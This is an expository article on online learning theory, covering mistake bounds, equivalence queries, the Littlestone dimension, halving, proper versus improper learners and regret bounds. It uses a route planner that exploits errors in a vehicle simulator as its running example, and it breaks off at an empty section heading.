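# Mistake bounds and equivalence queries: how many counterexamples it takes to correct a model

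## The planner, the model and the count of repairs

Online learning theory, a part of theoretical computer science, studies learners who receive their corrections one at a time. Its basic quantity is the mistake bound, the largest number of wrong predictions a learner can make, whatever the truth is and whatever order the inputs come in. Two papers published back to back in the journal *Machine Learning* gave the theory its standard form. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, counted wrong predictions. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, counted the complete models a learner has to propose before one is right.

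The theory is relevant to anyone who plans with an imperfect model. Suppose a team connects a vehicle simulator to a planner, a program that tries thousands of routes and speeds in the simulator and returns the one with the best predicted time. The simulator overstates the grip of tyres on wet cobbles, so the planner returns a route that crosses an old town in the rain at 70 km/h, and the real car slides off at the second corner. The engineers correct the grip on cobbles and run the planner again. Now the fastest route crosses a steel bridge, where the simulator is wrong about something else. Each correction improves the simulator, but nothing so far shows that the corrections will ever end.

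The simulator's average accuracy is a poor guide when a planner searches for the route with the best score, because the search tends to pick routes that the simulator scores too highly. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, met this problem with a simulated robot arm that has to pick up a cube and put it down at a target. They trained a planner inside a frozen world model, a neural network that predicts what each action will do. When they inspected the failures, they found that one of their world models predicted that the cube would move with the arm even when the grasp had missed it. They let the planner act, collected the results, retrained the world model on them and then retrained the planner. Success on the shorter tasks rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with that world model, and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another. They ran two such rounds and kept whichever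 did better on validation tasks. For the first world model that was round one, so the second repair brought no further improvement. The planner exploited the model's errors less after the repairs but did not stop, and Sommer and Schilling leave open when the exploitation comes back.

### The terms

To count repairs, the theory treats both the simulator and the real car as functions from inputs to 0 or 1. An input is, say, a stretch of road with its surface and a speed, and the output is 1 if the car stays on the road and 0 if it does not. The *hypothesis class* is the set of functions that the engineers admit as candidates, for instance every simulator they can get by choosing a grip value for each surface. The problem is *realizable* if the real car's function is in that set. Most of the guarantees assume this, but it is hardly ever literally true for a physical vehicle. If grip also depends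 on tyre temperature and no candidate includes temperature, some error will remain whatever grip values the engineers choose.

An *exploit* is a plan that the model rates safe or good but that fails in the real system because the model is wrong somewhere along it. A *counterexample* is a single input on which the model and the real system disagree, together with the true output. To get a counterexample from an exploit, the engineers have to find the corner of the crashed route where the model was wrong. If they can't find it, they can treat whole routes as inputs, but then they learn much less from each crash. The *version space* is the set of members of the class that agree with everything observed so far.

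A *proper* learner may propose only members of the class, so every repaired simulator is again a list of grip values. An *improper* learner may propose any function, such as a majority vote over all the grip settings still in the version space. Improper learners sometimes need far fewer corrections, but a proposal may not be a valid object of the kind being learned. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of learning a ranking from pairs that the learner has put in the wrong order. A majority vote over the surviving rankings can place *a* above *b*, *b* above *c* and *c* above *a*, which is not a ranking. Similarly, a majority vote over grip settings could describe a tyre that is impossible to make.

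### Two games

Littlestone's game goes in trials, and one target function stays fixed throughout.

1. The learner receives an input.
2. The learner predicts 0 or 1.
3. The learner finds out whether the prediction was right.

Let M_A(f) be the largest number of mistakes that a learner *A* makes on a target *f* over all possible sequences of inputs. The mistake bound of *A* for a class is the largest M_A(f) over the targets *f* in the class, and the optimal mistake bound is the smallest that any learner can achieve. Littlestone makes no assumption about where the inputs come from, so an adversary may choose them. The bound therefore limits how many mistakes the learner makes but not when it makes them. An adversary can repeat one easy input a million times before presenting one that the learner gets wrong.

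In Angluin's game, the learner makes *equivalence queries* about a hidden subset L* of some universe, rather than receiving a stream of inputs. L* is equivalent to a function that outputs 1 exactly on the members of L*.

1. The learner proposes a complete set L.
2. If L equals L*, the answer is yes.
3. If not, the answer is no, along with some element that belongs to one of the two sets and not the other.

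The choice of counterexample is arbitrary, so a successful method has to work whichever one it receives. Angluin illustrates this with poker. Let L* be all pairs of hands in which the first beats the second, and suppose the learner proposes "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value". One counterexample is a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, which fits the description although the first hand loses. Another is a queen-high hand against a jack-high hand, which doesn't fit the description although the first hand wins. Either counterexample is a valid answer. The learner succeeds when it stops with a set that is exactly L*.

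### Converting one count into the other

Littlestone showed that the two counts differ by at most one. The proofs are short and rely on the fact that a deterministic prediction learner always has a complete model. At any point, the predictions it would make for each possible next input define a function, called its *current hypothesis*. A copy of the learner's internal state is enough to represent this function, without running the learner on every input.

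Suppose first that a prediction learner *A* makes at most M mistakes. A query learner can propose *A*'s current hypothesis, which gives the prediction *A* would make on each input. If the answer is yes, the query learner stops. If it receives a counterexample, *A* would have got that input wrong, so the query learner feeds the input to *A*, reports the mistake, and proposes *A*'s new hypothesis. Every proposal after the first follows a mistake by *A*, so the query learner makes at most M + 1 queries.

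Now suppose a query learner *B* identifies every function in the class with at most Q queries. A prediction learner can answer each input using *B*'s current proposal while *B* waits for a reply to its query. When a prediction is wrong, the input is a counterexample, which the prediction learner passes to *B*. *B* then either proposes a new function or reports the true one. Each mistake uses up one query, so the prediction learner makes at most Q mistakes.

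For the vehicle, this means that a learner with a mistake bound of ten needs at most eleven simulators and crashes at most ten times. The proposals in the first conversion are whatever functions *A* uses, and these may lie outside the class. Angluin requires most of her query learners to propose functions from the class, so her lower bounds can be far above Littlestone's mistake bounds for the same class without contradicting them.

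The learner in the second conversion changes its model only after a mistake. Littlestone, following Haussler, calls such a learner *conservative*. The engineers work the same way, revising the simulator after a crash and leaving it alone after a good drive. Ignoring correct predictions does not worsen the worst-case mistake bound. To see why, take any learner with mistake bound M, and after every correct prediction restore its state to what it was before the trial. The learner then develops as though it had seen only the inputs it got wrong. Those inputs are themselves a legitimate sequence, and the original learner would err on every one of them, so there are at most M. A learner that also uses its successes may make fewer mistakes on easier sequences, but its best possible worst-case guarantee is no better.

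### Where the planner departs from the games

In the loop, the engineers are the learner and each release of the simulator is a proposed model. The planner and the road together answer the query. The planner picks a plan, and driving it on the road tests the model. Braverman and colleagues revived Angluin's game with a similar cycle in mind, in which a developer deploys a model, users flag a bad output, and the developer revises the model. The loop fits the game well, though imprecisely in a few places.

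**The planner finds only errors that make a plan look better than it is.** If the simulator wrongly rates a route as dangerous, that route never scores best, so the car never takes it and the error stays. The planner answers only a weaker question, which Angluin calls a *subset query*. The learner proposes a set L, and the answer is yes if L lies wholly inside the target set L*; otherwise it is an element of L that is not in L*. If L is the set of plans that the model rates good and L* is the set of plans that are good, an exploit is such an element.

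Littlestone's upper bounds still hold after this change. They apply to every sequence of inputs, including sequences in which all the errors point the same way, so the number of exploits can't exceed the mistake bound. Lower bounds may not hold. A more favourable result from Braverman and colleagues doesn't carry over. They show that proper learners can match the optimal mistake bound, up to a constant factor and in expectation, when the source of counterexamples treats the proposal and the truth interchangeably. A planner doesn't, because swapping the model and the road turns an error in the model's favour into an error against it, which the planner will not report.

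The one-sidedness also makes the number of exploits a bad measure on its own. A simulator that predicts a crash on every road produces no exploits, but it also rules out every journey. A useful guarantee must therefore also count the good plans that the model rejects. Learning theorists call this kind of feedback *apple tasting*, because the only way to find out whether an apple is good is to eat it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) counts both the bad apples eaten and the good ones passed over when an adversary chooses the apples. In the realizable case, the expected number of mistakes over T rounds either stays constant, grows like √T, or grows like T. The √T rate does not occur with full feedback. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner choose which of n apples to consider next, which comes close to a planner that picks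 its own routes and drives only those it rates good. The possible rates are then constant, unbounded but no faster than log n, roughly √n, and n.

A small case shows where the square root comes from. A district has 100 mountain roads, of which at most one is passable in winter, and the planner must approve or refuse 100 trips over each, 10,000 in all. If it tries every road once, as many as 100 trips may fail. If it leaves a road untried, that road may be the passable one, in which case it wrongly refuses 100 trips. Either policy risks about 100 mistakes, the square root of the number of trips. If the planner were told whether each trip would have succeeded, including those it refused, it could refuse everything until it saw a success and make at most one mistake.

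**The planner may stop before the model is right.** Angluin's learner has to learn L* exactly. Braverman and colleagues relax this requirement. Their environment must accept a correct model, but it may also accept a wrong one that is good enough. In practice, the loop usually ends this way. The planner finds a route that scores well, the car drives it without trouble, and nobody checks the model on the roads the car did not use. The remaining errors are harmless until the destination changes. Then the loop starts again, but the earlier mistakes still count toward the mistake bound, which holds for every order of inputs and so covers all the destinations together. If the bound is ten and the car crashed six times while the model was being corrected for the first destination, it can crash at most four more times for all the others, provided that the engineers keep the old corrections when they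 make new ones. Retraining a neural network, as Sommer and Schilling did, gives no such guarantee.

**A failed search for an exploit does not prove that none exists.** An equivalence query assumes an oracle that returns a counterexample whenever there is one, but a planner's search is limited and can miss one. *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) gives an example from a task in which a pusher moves a block. At one decision in one scene, the planner revised its plan four times and went on to succeed. When it made twelve revisions at that decision, with every other decision on the same settings, it found a plan with a better predicted score but failed the task, although the block ended up in nearly the same pose. One scene is not enough to tell how common this is. It does show that a failing plan can lie just beyond the reach of a shorter search, so a faster computer may find new counterexamples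 to a model that seemed fully corrected.

Angluin suggested random tests as a practical substitute for the oracle, and these give a model that is probably approximately correct under the test distribution. This guarantee is weak against a planner, which searches for high scores wherever they are instead of sampling from the test distribution. With random tests, engineers cannot be certain that the repair loop is over. The bound on the number of repairs still holds, because an exploit found five years later counts as one of the mistakes it allows.

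### Three possible answers

How many repairs may be needed depends on the class. Ideally, the class has a *uniform bound*, one number that limits the mistakes for every true system in the class and every order of inputs. The engineers can then plan for that many repairs before the first drive. Every finite class has a uniform bound, and in general the Littlestone dimension of a class gives the smallest such bound.

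The next best case is a number of repairs that is finite for each true system but has no common limit. Suppose the candidates form an endless list of simulators, and the engineers always use the first one that agrees with everything seen so far. If the truth is simulator k, every crash rules out at least one of the k − 1 simulators ahead of it, so there are at most k − 1 repairs. The loop is certain to end, but nobody can say when because nobody knows k. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (Lu, 2023) shows that the classes that allow this are exactly those that split into a countable list of pieces, each with a uniform mistake bound. If the truth lies in the n-th piece and that piece has optimal mistake bound d, Lu's learner makes at most (d + n)² mistakes.

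In the worst case, the counterexamples never end. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues prove in *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) that, in a game like Littlestone's, either a learner can make only finitely many mistakes on every sequence or an adversary can force a mistake in every round. The adversary can do this exactly when the class has an infinite mistake tree, a branching plan of inputs that never ends and on which every finite run of answers fits some member of the class. For example, if the unknown is a threshold at some whole number, the mistakes always end, although no single limit on their number holds for every threshold. If the threshold may be any real number, the adversary can force mistakes forever.

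The adversary in that theorem need not choose the true system in advance, as long as its answers so far fit at least one member of the class. Lu shows that this makes no difference to the best uniform bound, but it can matter a great deal for the other two answers. Suppose the safe speed on a bend is some unknown fraction. The fractions can be put in a list, so if the speed is fixed beforehand, engineers who work down the list make finitely many repairs. An adversary who can keep changing the speed within the gap left by past answers can make them wrong every time. The safe speed on a real bend does not change in response to the engineers' repairs, so Lu's version, in which the true system is fixed first, describes it better. An opponent who studies each repair before answering it is closer to the adversary of Bousquet and colleagues.

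## A finite list of candidate models

Suppose the engineers can list every simulator that might be right. They distinguish six road surfaces and ten possible grip values for each, which makes 10⁶ simulators, and one of them matches the real car exactly. This is the simplest realizable case, and a uniform bound follows from the length of the list.

The rule for an endless list, to use a simulator that fits everything observed so far until it fails, also works for a finite list. With N candidates it allows at most N − 1 mistakes, so with a million candidates it would allow up to 999,999 crashes. Sutherland and Hu (2025) begin with this rule in their course notes, *Online Learning*, and quickly improve on it.

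### Halving

The *halving algorithm* predicts by vote instead of using a single simulator. For each input, the learner runs every simulator in the version space and predicts the output that most of them give, breaking ties either way. If the prediction is wrong, at least half of the simulators gave a wrong output, and the learner deletes all that did. After M mistakes, at most N/2^M simulators remain. The true one is always among them, so N/2^M is at least 1, and M is at most log₂ N.

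For a million candidates, log₂ N is about 19.93. The number of mistakes is a whole number, so the bound is 19. In the slowest case, the version space shrinks from 1,000,000 to 500,000, then to 250,000, and so on through 7 and 3 to 1, which takes 19 mistakes. A learner who proposes complete models therefore needs at most 20 equivalence queries, 19 for wrong models and one for the correct model.

The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a much longer list raises it only slightly. If the engineers suspect that tyre pressure matters and add ten pressure settings, the list grows to ten million and the bound rises from 19 to 23. If they leave pressure out and it does matter, they have no bound. For limiting crashes, it is therefore nearly always better to include a doubtful candidate. Computing time limits the list, because a single vote now takes ten million simulator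 runs and the planner has to compare thousands of routes.

The vote can give more weight to more plausible candidates. *The Mistake-Bound model*, lecture slides based on notes by the computer scientist Avrim Blum, describes one way to do this. Each candidate has a description in bits, and a candidate with an s-bit description gets weight 2^−s. No description is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. The learner predicts the output with more weight behind it, so each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight. If the true candidate's description has s bits, its weight of 2^−s always remains, so the learner makes at most s mistakes.

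The weighted vote also works for endless lists. A standard code for whole numbers uses 2⌊log₂ k⌋ + 1 bits for the number k. If the truth is simulator number 1,000,000, the weighted vote makes at most 39 mistakes, while an engineer who works down the list may make 999,999. No single limit covers every simulator on the list, but the limit for each one grows far more slowly with its position than it does for the engineer.

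### Lists that are easier than they are long

The halving bound depends only on the number of candidates, and it can be far higher than the number of mistakes a learner needs to make. Suppose exactly one of a million mountain roads is passable in winter. There is one candidate for each road, so the bound is again 19. But a learner who predicts "impassable" until it is wrong makes only one mistake, because that mistake identifies the passable road. Halving also makes only one mistake here, because the majority always predicts "impassable". A proper learner, who must name a passable road in every proposal, does far worse. Littlestone used functions of this kind, each equal to 1 at a single point, to show that log₂ N need not be tight.

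Halving can also make more mistakes than necessary. Littlestone's example has nine candidates and eight inputs, which we can treat as mountain roads. In each of candidates 1 to 5, the only passable road is the one with the same number as the candidate. In candidates 6 to 9, road 6 is always passable, and the candidates differ over roads 7 and 8: neither is passable, only 8, only 7, or both.

Suppose the first question is about road 6. Five candidates say "impassable" and four say "open", so halving predicts "impassable". If the road turns out to be open, candidates 6 to 9 survive. Road 7 splits them two against two, and road 8 splits the remaining pair. If halving predicts "impassable" on ties and candidate 9 is correct, it makes three mistakes.

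A learner can guarantee at most two mistakes. On road 6 it should predict "passable", against the majority of candidates. If that is wrong, candidates 1 to 5 survive, and the learner can guarantee at most one more mistake because each of them has a single passable road. If it is right, four candidates survive, and the learner can guarantee at most two mistakes on them. The five candidates are easier to tell apart than the four, and halving does not take this into account. Littlestone also checked the other seven roads and found that, for each, at least one of the two possible answers leaves a set of candidates on which a learner can guarantee at most one mistake.

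### Mistake trees

The number of mistakes that an adversary can force is a better measure of a class than the number of candidates in it. Littlestone defined this measure using the *mistake tree*. Each branching point holds an input and has two branches below it, one for the output 0 and one for the output 1. Every path from the top to the bottom must agree with at least one candidate. The tree is *complete* to depth d if every path passes through exactly d inputs. The *Littlestone dimension* of a class is the depth of its deepest complete mistake tree. It is 0 for a single candidate and infinite if there are complete trees of every depth.

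Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz (2009) draw a tree with four candidates and three inputs in *Agnostic Online Learning*. In the version below, which uses roads, 1 means that the car stays on the road at a given speed.

| Simulator | Wet cobbles | Steel bridge | Gravel bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first input in the tree is the cobbles. If the car slides there, the next input is the bridge, which separates A from B. If the car holds, the next input is the gravel, which separates C from D. Each of the tree's four paths ends at a different simulator.

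Suppose an adversary uses this tree to choose its questions and answers. It first asks about the cobbles, and the learner predicts that the car will hold. The adversary answers that it slid, which is one mistake and rules out C and D. The adversary then asks about the bridge. The learner predicts a slide, and the adversary answers that the car held, which is a second mistake. Both answers are allowed because simulator B agrees with them. If the learner had predicted the opposite at either point, the adversary would have taken the other branch and ended at a different simulator. The adversary can therefore always force two mistakes, and four candidates allow at most log₂ 4 = 2, so the dimension of this class is exactly 2.

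The same walk works for any class. With a complete tree of depth d, the adversary presents the input at the top, gives the answer that contradicts the learner's prediction, follows the branch for that answer, and repeats this to the bottom. The learner makes d mistakes, and some candidate fits all the answers. Because the learner is deterministic, the adversary can work out the whole exchange beforehand and fix that candidate as the truth from the start. Randomising does not help the learner much. Ben-David and colleagues point out that if the adversary tosses a coin to choose the branch at each input, any learner is wrong half the time on average, so it makes at least d/2 mistakes in expectation.

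The trees have to be complete because a long path on its own doesn't force many mistakes. Suppose exactly one road among a million is passable. An adversary can answer "impassable" 999,999 times in a row, but a learner who keeps predicting "impassable" makes no mistakes on those answers. Each branch off that path ends immediately, because the answer "passable" leaves a single candidate. The deepest complete tree therefore has depth 1, which matches the one mistake this learner can make. It would still have depth 1 if the list of roads were endless, so an infinite class can have a uniform mistake bound.

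### The standard optimal algorithm

A learner that uses Littlestone's *standard optimal algorithm* makes at most d mistakes against any adversary. Like halving, the algorithm keeps a version space, and for each input it splits that space into the candidates that output 0 and those that output 1. It predicts the output of the side with the larger Littlestone dimension, even if that side contains fewer candidates.

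Suppose the version space has dimension k and the learner makes a mistake. The side that survives is the one the learner predicted against, so its dimension is no larger than the other side's. If the surviving side still had dimension k, both sides would, and each would have a complete tree of depth k. Joining those trees under the current input would give the whole version space a complete tree of depth k + 1, which is impossible because its dimension is k. So every mistake lowers the dimension by at least one. The dimension starts at d and can't fall below 0 while the true candidate remains in the version space, so the learner makes at most d mistakes.

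Together the two proofs show that the Littlestone dimension d equals the optimal mistake bound. A query learner that proposes this algorithm's predictions needs at most d + 1 equivalence queries. Chase and Mehalel (2026), in *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning*, restate the theorem for a game of T rounds, where the best mistake bound is the smaller of T and d. They add that randomising improves this bound by at most a factor of two when the learner may propose any function.

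The dimension is 18 for the engineers' million simulators if each grip value implies its own top safe speed on its surface. With ten possible speeds on a surface, the halving bound allows at most three mistakes there, and an adversary who keeps asking about the middle of the remaining range can force three. The car's behavior on one surface gives no information about the others, so the counts for the six surfaces add up. Halving's guarantee of at most 19 mistakes is only one worse than the best possible.

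### The VC dimension as a floor

Finding the deepest tree can be difficult, so a simpler lower bound is useful. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, some candidate gives those outputs. The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

Any shattered set of k inputs gives a complete mistake tree of depth k. Put one of the inputs at the top, another at both points on the next level, a third at all four points below those, and so on. Every path then assigns some pattern of outputs to the k inputs, and some candidate matches it. Hence

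VC dimension ≤ Littlestone dimension ≤ log₂ N.

If the engineers had 20 surfaces, each simply good or bad, their 2²⁰ simulators would shatter a set of 20 test stretches, one for each surface. All three numbers would be 20. No learner could guarantee fewer than 20 mistakes, so halving would be optimal.

The lower bound from the VC dimension can also be too low. Simulators A to D do not shatter any two of the three roads, because no simulator has the car hold on both the cobbles and the bridge, none has it hold on both the bridge and the gravel, and none has it slide on the cobbles but hold on the gravel. The VC dimension is therefore 1, but the adversary can still force two mistakes if it waits until after the first answer to choose between the other two roads. For a safe limit on a scale of 2ⁿ settings, the VC dimension is 1 and the optimal mistake bound is n, so the gap can be arbitrarily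 large.

The VC dimension governs how many examples a learner needs when the examples are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. If the VC dimension is small, random test drives will soon produce a model that is accurate on typical roads, but this doesn't limit the number of exploits.

An adversary who must commit to its inputs in advance falls somewhere in between. *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning* (Chase, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) studies learners who see the whole list of inputs, without the outputs, before the game begins. The best guarantee for these learners can be much smaller than d, but never smaller than the order of √d. A test team plays this easier game if it fixes its routes for the season and shows them to the modellers. If a planner instead chooses each route after seeing the latest repair, the game is Littlestone's and the full d applies.

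### What optimal play costs

Halving needs only a list of candidates and a way to run them, so the work for each prediction grows in proportion to the number of candidates that remain. The standard optimal algorithm must compute the Littlestone dimension of two subclasses before each prediction. Frances and Litman showed in 1998 that, under common complexity-theoretic assumptions, no algorithm computes this dimension in polynomial time, even given a complete table of every candidate's output on every input.

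The dimension is also hard to estimate. A recursive method finds it exactly in about n^(log n) steps, where n is the size of the table. That is more than any polynomial and less than an exponential. Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017), in *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension*, proved that even getting within a certain constant factor takes nearly that long, assuming that 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, takes exponential time even for randomised algorithms. Manurangsi (2022), in *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique*, used a stronger assumption of the same kind to show that no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within any factor that grows more slowly than log n. Since the dimension never exceeds log₂ N, always answering 1 is already within a factor of log n, so under that assumption no polynomial-time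 estimate is essentially better in the worst case.

These results matter less when the list is short. With a million candidates, halving makes at most 19 mistakes whatever the dimension is, so engineers who cannot compute the dimension suffer at most 18 avoidable crashes. They can also check directly whether the dimension is very small. For example, a program can test whether a class has a complete tree of depth 2 by trying every input at the top and every input at each of the two points below. Each extra level multiplies the work by roughly twice the number of inputs.

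Manurangsi and Rubinstein point out that the hardness result rules out a fast optimal learner only if the learner can also state its own exact mistake bound. They add that the adversary's task must be hard as well. If a fast program could always find the most damaging next input, one could use it to build the entire worst-case tree, with at most N − 1 calls, and read off the dimension. They wonder whether this means that the mistake-bound model is too pessimistic. That is plausible for a planner, which searches for the fastest route rather than the most repairs. Even a planner built to maximise repairs could not always find the worst sequence. But this doesn't justify promising the engineers a smaller number of repairs, since a planner may reach a bad sequence by chance.

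The problem is worse when the list is too long to store. For some infinite classes, no program can carry out the standard optimal algorithm, even though the dimension is finite. *Simple online learning with consistent oracle* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2023) therefore studies a learner that can access the class only through a *consistent oracle*, a routine that returns some member of the class that fits all the data so far. Engineering teams often have a similar routine, a calibration program that adjusts the grip values until the simulator reproduces the driving record.

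If the learner simply adopts whatever model the calibration program returns, the bound is again N − 1 mistakes. Kozachinskiy and Steifer's learner instead takes a majority vote over models that the oracle returned earlier, and it makes at most on the order of 256^d mistakes. For d = 10 that is about 10²⁴, which is too large to be useful in planning a test programme, but the bound is finite even for an infinite list of models. They also showed that no learner with this kind of access can guarantee fewer than 3^d mistakes, which is 59,049 for d = 10, compared with 10 for the standard optimal algorithm.

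A slightly weaker lower bound of 2^(d+1) − 1 has a short proof. The adversary presents that many different inputs and contradicts every prediction, and each time the oracle returns any function that fits the answers so far. The learner makes 2^(d+1) − 1 mistakes and sees at most that many functions. By the halving bound, a set of that size has Littlestone dimension at most d, so everything the learner saw could have come from a class of dimension d. Kozachinskiy and Steifer think the number of mistakes may be much smaller in practice. Still, their lower bound suggests that a team should use what it knows about how its candidates differ and not rely on calibration alone.

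### When no candidate is right

All of this assumes that the true system is on the list. Suppose that tyre temperature matters and none of the million simulators includes it. On Monday the car holds the cobbles at 50 km/h with warm tyres, and on Tuesday it slides at the same speed with cold ones. Every simulator gives a single output for cobbles at 50 km/h, so the two records together eliminate the whole list. The version space is then empty, and halving has no simulators left to base a prediction on. Records of different inputs can also eliminate every candidate. For example, a car that slides on the cobbles and holds on the gravel bend fits none of the simulators A to D.

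An empty version space does not prove that the truth was missing, because some of the records may be wrong. A gust of wind may have pushed the car off a road that it would normally hold. Ben-David and colleagues considered the case in which one candidate is right but each reported outcome is wrong, independently, with probability at most γ, where γ is below one half. Their learner never deletes a candidate and only reduces its weight each time it disagrees with a report. Measured against the true function, the expected number of mistakes is at most

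ln N / (1 − 2√(γ(1 − γ))).

With a million candidates and reports that are wrong a quarter of the time, this bound is about 103, however long the car drives. Random errors in the reports therefore increase the bound, but it remains uniform.

If the true model is not on the list, no finite mistake bound holds. Ben-David and colleagues recall a 1965 argument by Thomas Cover that needs only two candidates, one that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 1. The adversary gives whichever answer contradicts the learner's prediction. After T rounds the learner has made T mistakes, while the better of the two candidates has made at most T/2. The argument extends to any class with at least two functions, since the adversary can repeat an input on which they differ. A learner therefore has to randomise to get any useful guarantee without a true candidate, as *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice*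 (2023) notes.

A planner that chooses the inputs can have a similar effect to Cover's adversary, even though a road does not change its grip to contradict a prediction. If every simulator on the list is wrong somewhere, the planner can find an exploit in whichever one the engineers release next. The engineers could record each failure as a special case outside the simulator, and this process must end if the real system is a fixed function with finitely many inputs. But it may take as many crashes as there are inputs, and the list of candidates does not improve that guarantee.

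The usual replacement for a mistake bound is a bound on *regret*, the number of mistakes the learner makes minus the number the best single candidate would have made on the same inputs. Such a bound is possible if the learner may make random choices and the true output is fixed before each choice is drawn. Ben-David and colleagues begin with a known method for N candidates.

1. Give every candidate weight 1.
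2. For each input, predict 1 with probability equal to the share of the total weight held by candidates that output 1.
3. When the true output arrives, multiply the weight of every candidate that was wrong by e^−η, where η is a fixed learning rate.

With η = √(8 ln N / T), the expected regret over T rounds is at most √(½ T ln N). For a million simulators and 10,000 drives, the bound is about 263 mistakes more than the best simulator makes. If the engineers know that the best simulator will make at most M* mistakes, they can choose η accordingly and expect at most M* + √(2M* ln N) + ln N mistakes in total. This bound is about 166 for M* = 100. For M* = 0 it is ln N, or about 14, so they lose almost nothing if the true system is on the list after all.

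The ln N bound is useless for infinite classes, so Ben-David and colleagues used the Littlestone dimension d instead. The standard optimal algorithm makes at most d mistakes when some candidate fits all the data. For each choice of at most d rounds out of T, they define an imaginary expert that runs this algorithm and reverses its prediction in exactly those rounds. Each candidate's predictions match those of one of these experts in every round. There are only about T^d experts, so the method above applies, with an expected regret of at most √(½ d T ln T).

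They also showed that no learner can do much better. The adversary takes a complete mistake tree of depth d and stays at each input for T/d rounds, tossing a coin for every output, so any learner is wrong half the time on average. The adversary then follows the branch for the output that came up more often. Some candidate agrees with the more frequent output at every input along this path. Since coin tosses rarely split evenly, this candidate makes fewer mistakes than the learner, with an expected difference of at least √(dT/8). For the engineers' simulators, with d = 18 and 10,000 drives, that is 150, so the guarantee of 263 is less than twice the best possible.

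The two bounds for general classes still differed by a factor of about √(ln T). *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) removed this factor by showing that the optimal regret is of order √(dT). The result came from studying whether a random sample from a stream still represents the whole stream when an adversary picks each item after seeing which earlier ones the sampler kept. For a given family of sets, a sample of limited size can do so exactly when the family has finite Littlestone dimension.

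Regret per drive shrinks with more drives. For a million simulators it is at most 2.6% after 10,000 drives and 0.26% after a million, if the engineers set η for the longer run. But the number of crashes no longer has a limit. If the best simulator on the list is wrong on one drive in a hundred, the learner's error rate will approach one in a hundred and may stay there. The engineers therefore can't use regret bounds to predict when the repair loop will end. If the best simulator is wrong too often, they need a list that contains a better one.

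The comparison with the best candidate is also limited to the inputs that the learner encountered, which the planner chose by searching the learner's model. If the planner had searched the best simulator instead, it would have driven other routes, and that simulator might have failed more or less often on them.

Finally, the random draw must come after the planner has committed to a route. If the engineers draw outputs for every stretch of road in advance and give the planner the finished simulator, the planner can search it for stretches where the drawn output is wrong, and the regret bound no longer applies. They could instead wait until the planner submits a route, then draw a simulator with probability proportional to its weight to approve or refuse it. But if the planner can keep resubmitting a refused route, some draw will eventually approve it. A refused route also produces no outcome,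 so the weights don't change.

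## One exceptional input among many

Halving and the standard optimal algorithm make few mistakes, but they may predict with functions that are not on the list of candidates. Engineers usually repair a simulator by adjusting its parameters after each crash until it reproduces every drive on record, and the version they release is still on the list. Refitting a model to all the data so far is therefore proper learning, and it can take far more counterexamples. The difference is largest when exactly one input behaves differently from all the others.

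Suppose exactly one of 1,000 mountain roads is open in winter. There are then 1,000 candidate models, one for each road that could be open. Learning theorists call this set of candidates the *singleton class*. Its Littlestone dimension is 1, and would still be 1 with more roads.

### One counterexample or n − 1

An improper learner can guess that every road is closed, and it then needs only one counterexample. A proper learner has to name one road as open. If it names road 5, the reply can be that road 5 is closed, which leaves the other 999 roads as candidates. Maass and Turan (1992), in *Lower Bound Methods and Separation Results for On-Line Learning Models*, credit Angluin with the exact count of n − 1 counterexamples for n roads. After n − 2 such replies, two candidates remain, and the learner may still name the wrong one. It never needs more than n − 1, because each counterexample rules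 out at least the road it named. Asking about the roads one at a time is no faster, since the answer can be "closed" 999 times in a row.

If the learner may also propose that no road is open, the number of counterexamples needed falls from n − 1 to 1, even though that model is known to be false. Maass and Turan found no such drop in the other basic classes they examined. They also noted that every proof then known of a gap between proper and improper learners worked by finding a copy of the singleton class inside a larger one. *Bounds in Query Learning* (2019) characterises proper learning by the Littlestone dimension and the strong consistency dimension. The strong consistency dimension is large here because "all closed" agrees with some candidate on any 999 of the roads.

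After 400 failures, 600 candidates still fit every recorded drive, and 599 of them are wrong. A calibration program has no basis in the data for choosing among them. This would hardly matter if test drives came at random, because, as Maass and Turan point out, essentially any candidate that fits examples from a fixed distribution is a good choice. A simulator that marks the wrong road as open is wrong about two roads in 1,000, so it would score 99.8% on a random test. But a planner that needs an open road will use the one the simulator marks as open, so simulators with 99.8% accuracy can send the car to a closed road 999 times in a row.

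### Why insist on a proper model

Braverman and colleagues give several good reasons not to solve the problem by releasing the improper model. Developers usually update a system by changing the parameters of a fixed architecture, which keeps them inside the class. A model from the class also takes less compute to run than a vote, and people may be able to interpret its parameters. Chase and Mehalel add that the class may be a list of feasible decisions, or of the moves open to a player, in which case a function outside it can't be carried out.

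The ranking example of Braverman and colleagues contains the singleton class. Suppose the true order of three routes A, B and C, from best to worst, is one of ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of these put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The majority vote is therefore a cycle, and a planner that uses it has no best route, because another route always ranks higher. Yet each of the three rankings disagrees with the cycle on exactly one pair. The pairs correspond to roads, the rankings to candidates with one open road, and the cycle to the model in which every road is closed. A learner needs one counterexample if it can propose the cycle, but may need two if it must propose a ranking.

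A proper learner can need more corrections when the ranking is longer. For example, 20 items in a fixed order give 20 allowed rankings, each starting at a different item and wrapping round at the end. The ranking that starts with item 7 puts item 6 last. Every other ranking puts 6 directly above 7, so the correction "6 belongs above 7" rules out only the ranking just proposed. A proper learner can therefore need 19 corrections, while the majority vote needs at most log₂ 20, rounded down to 4.

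### Drawing the model at random

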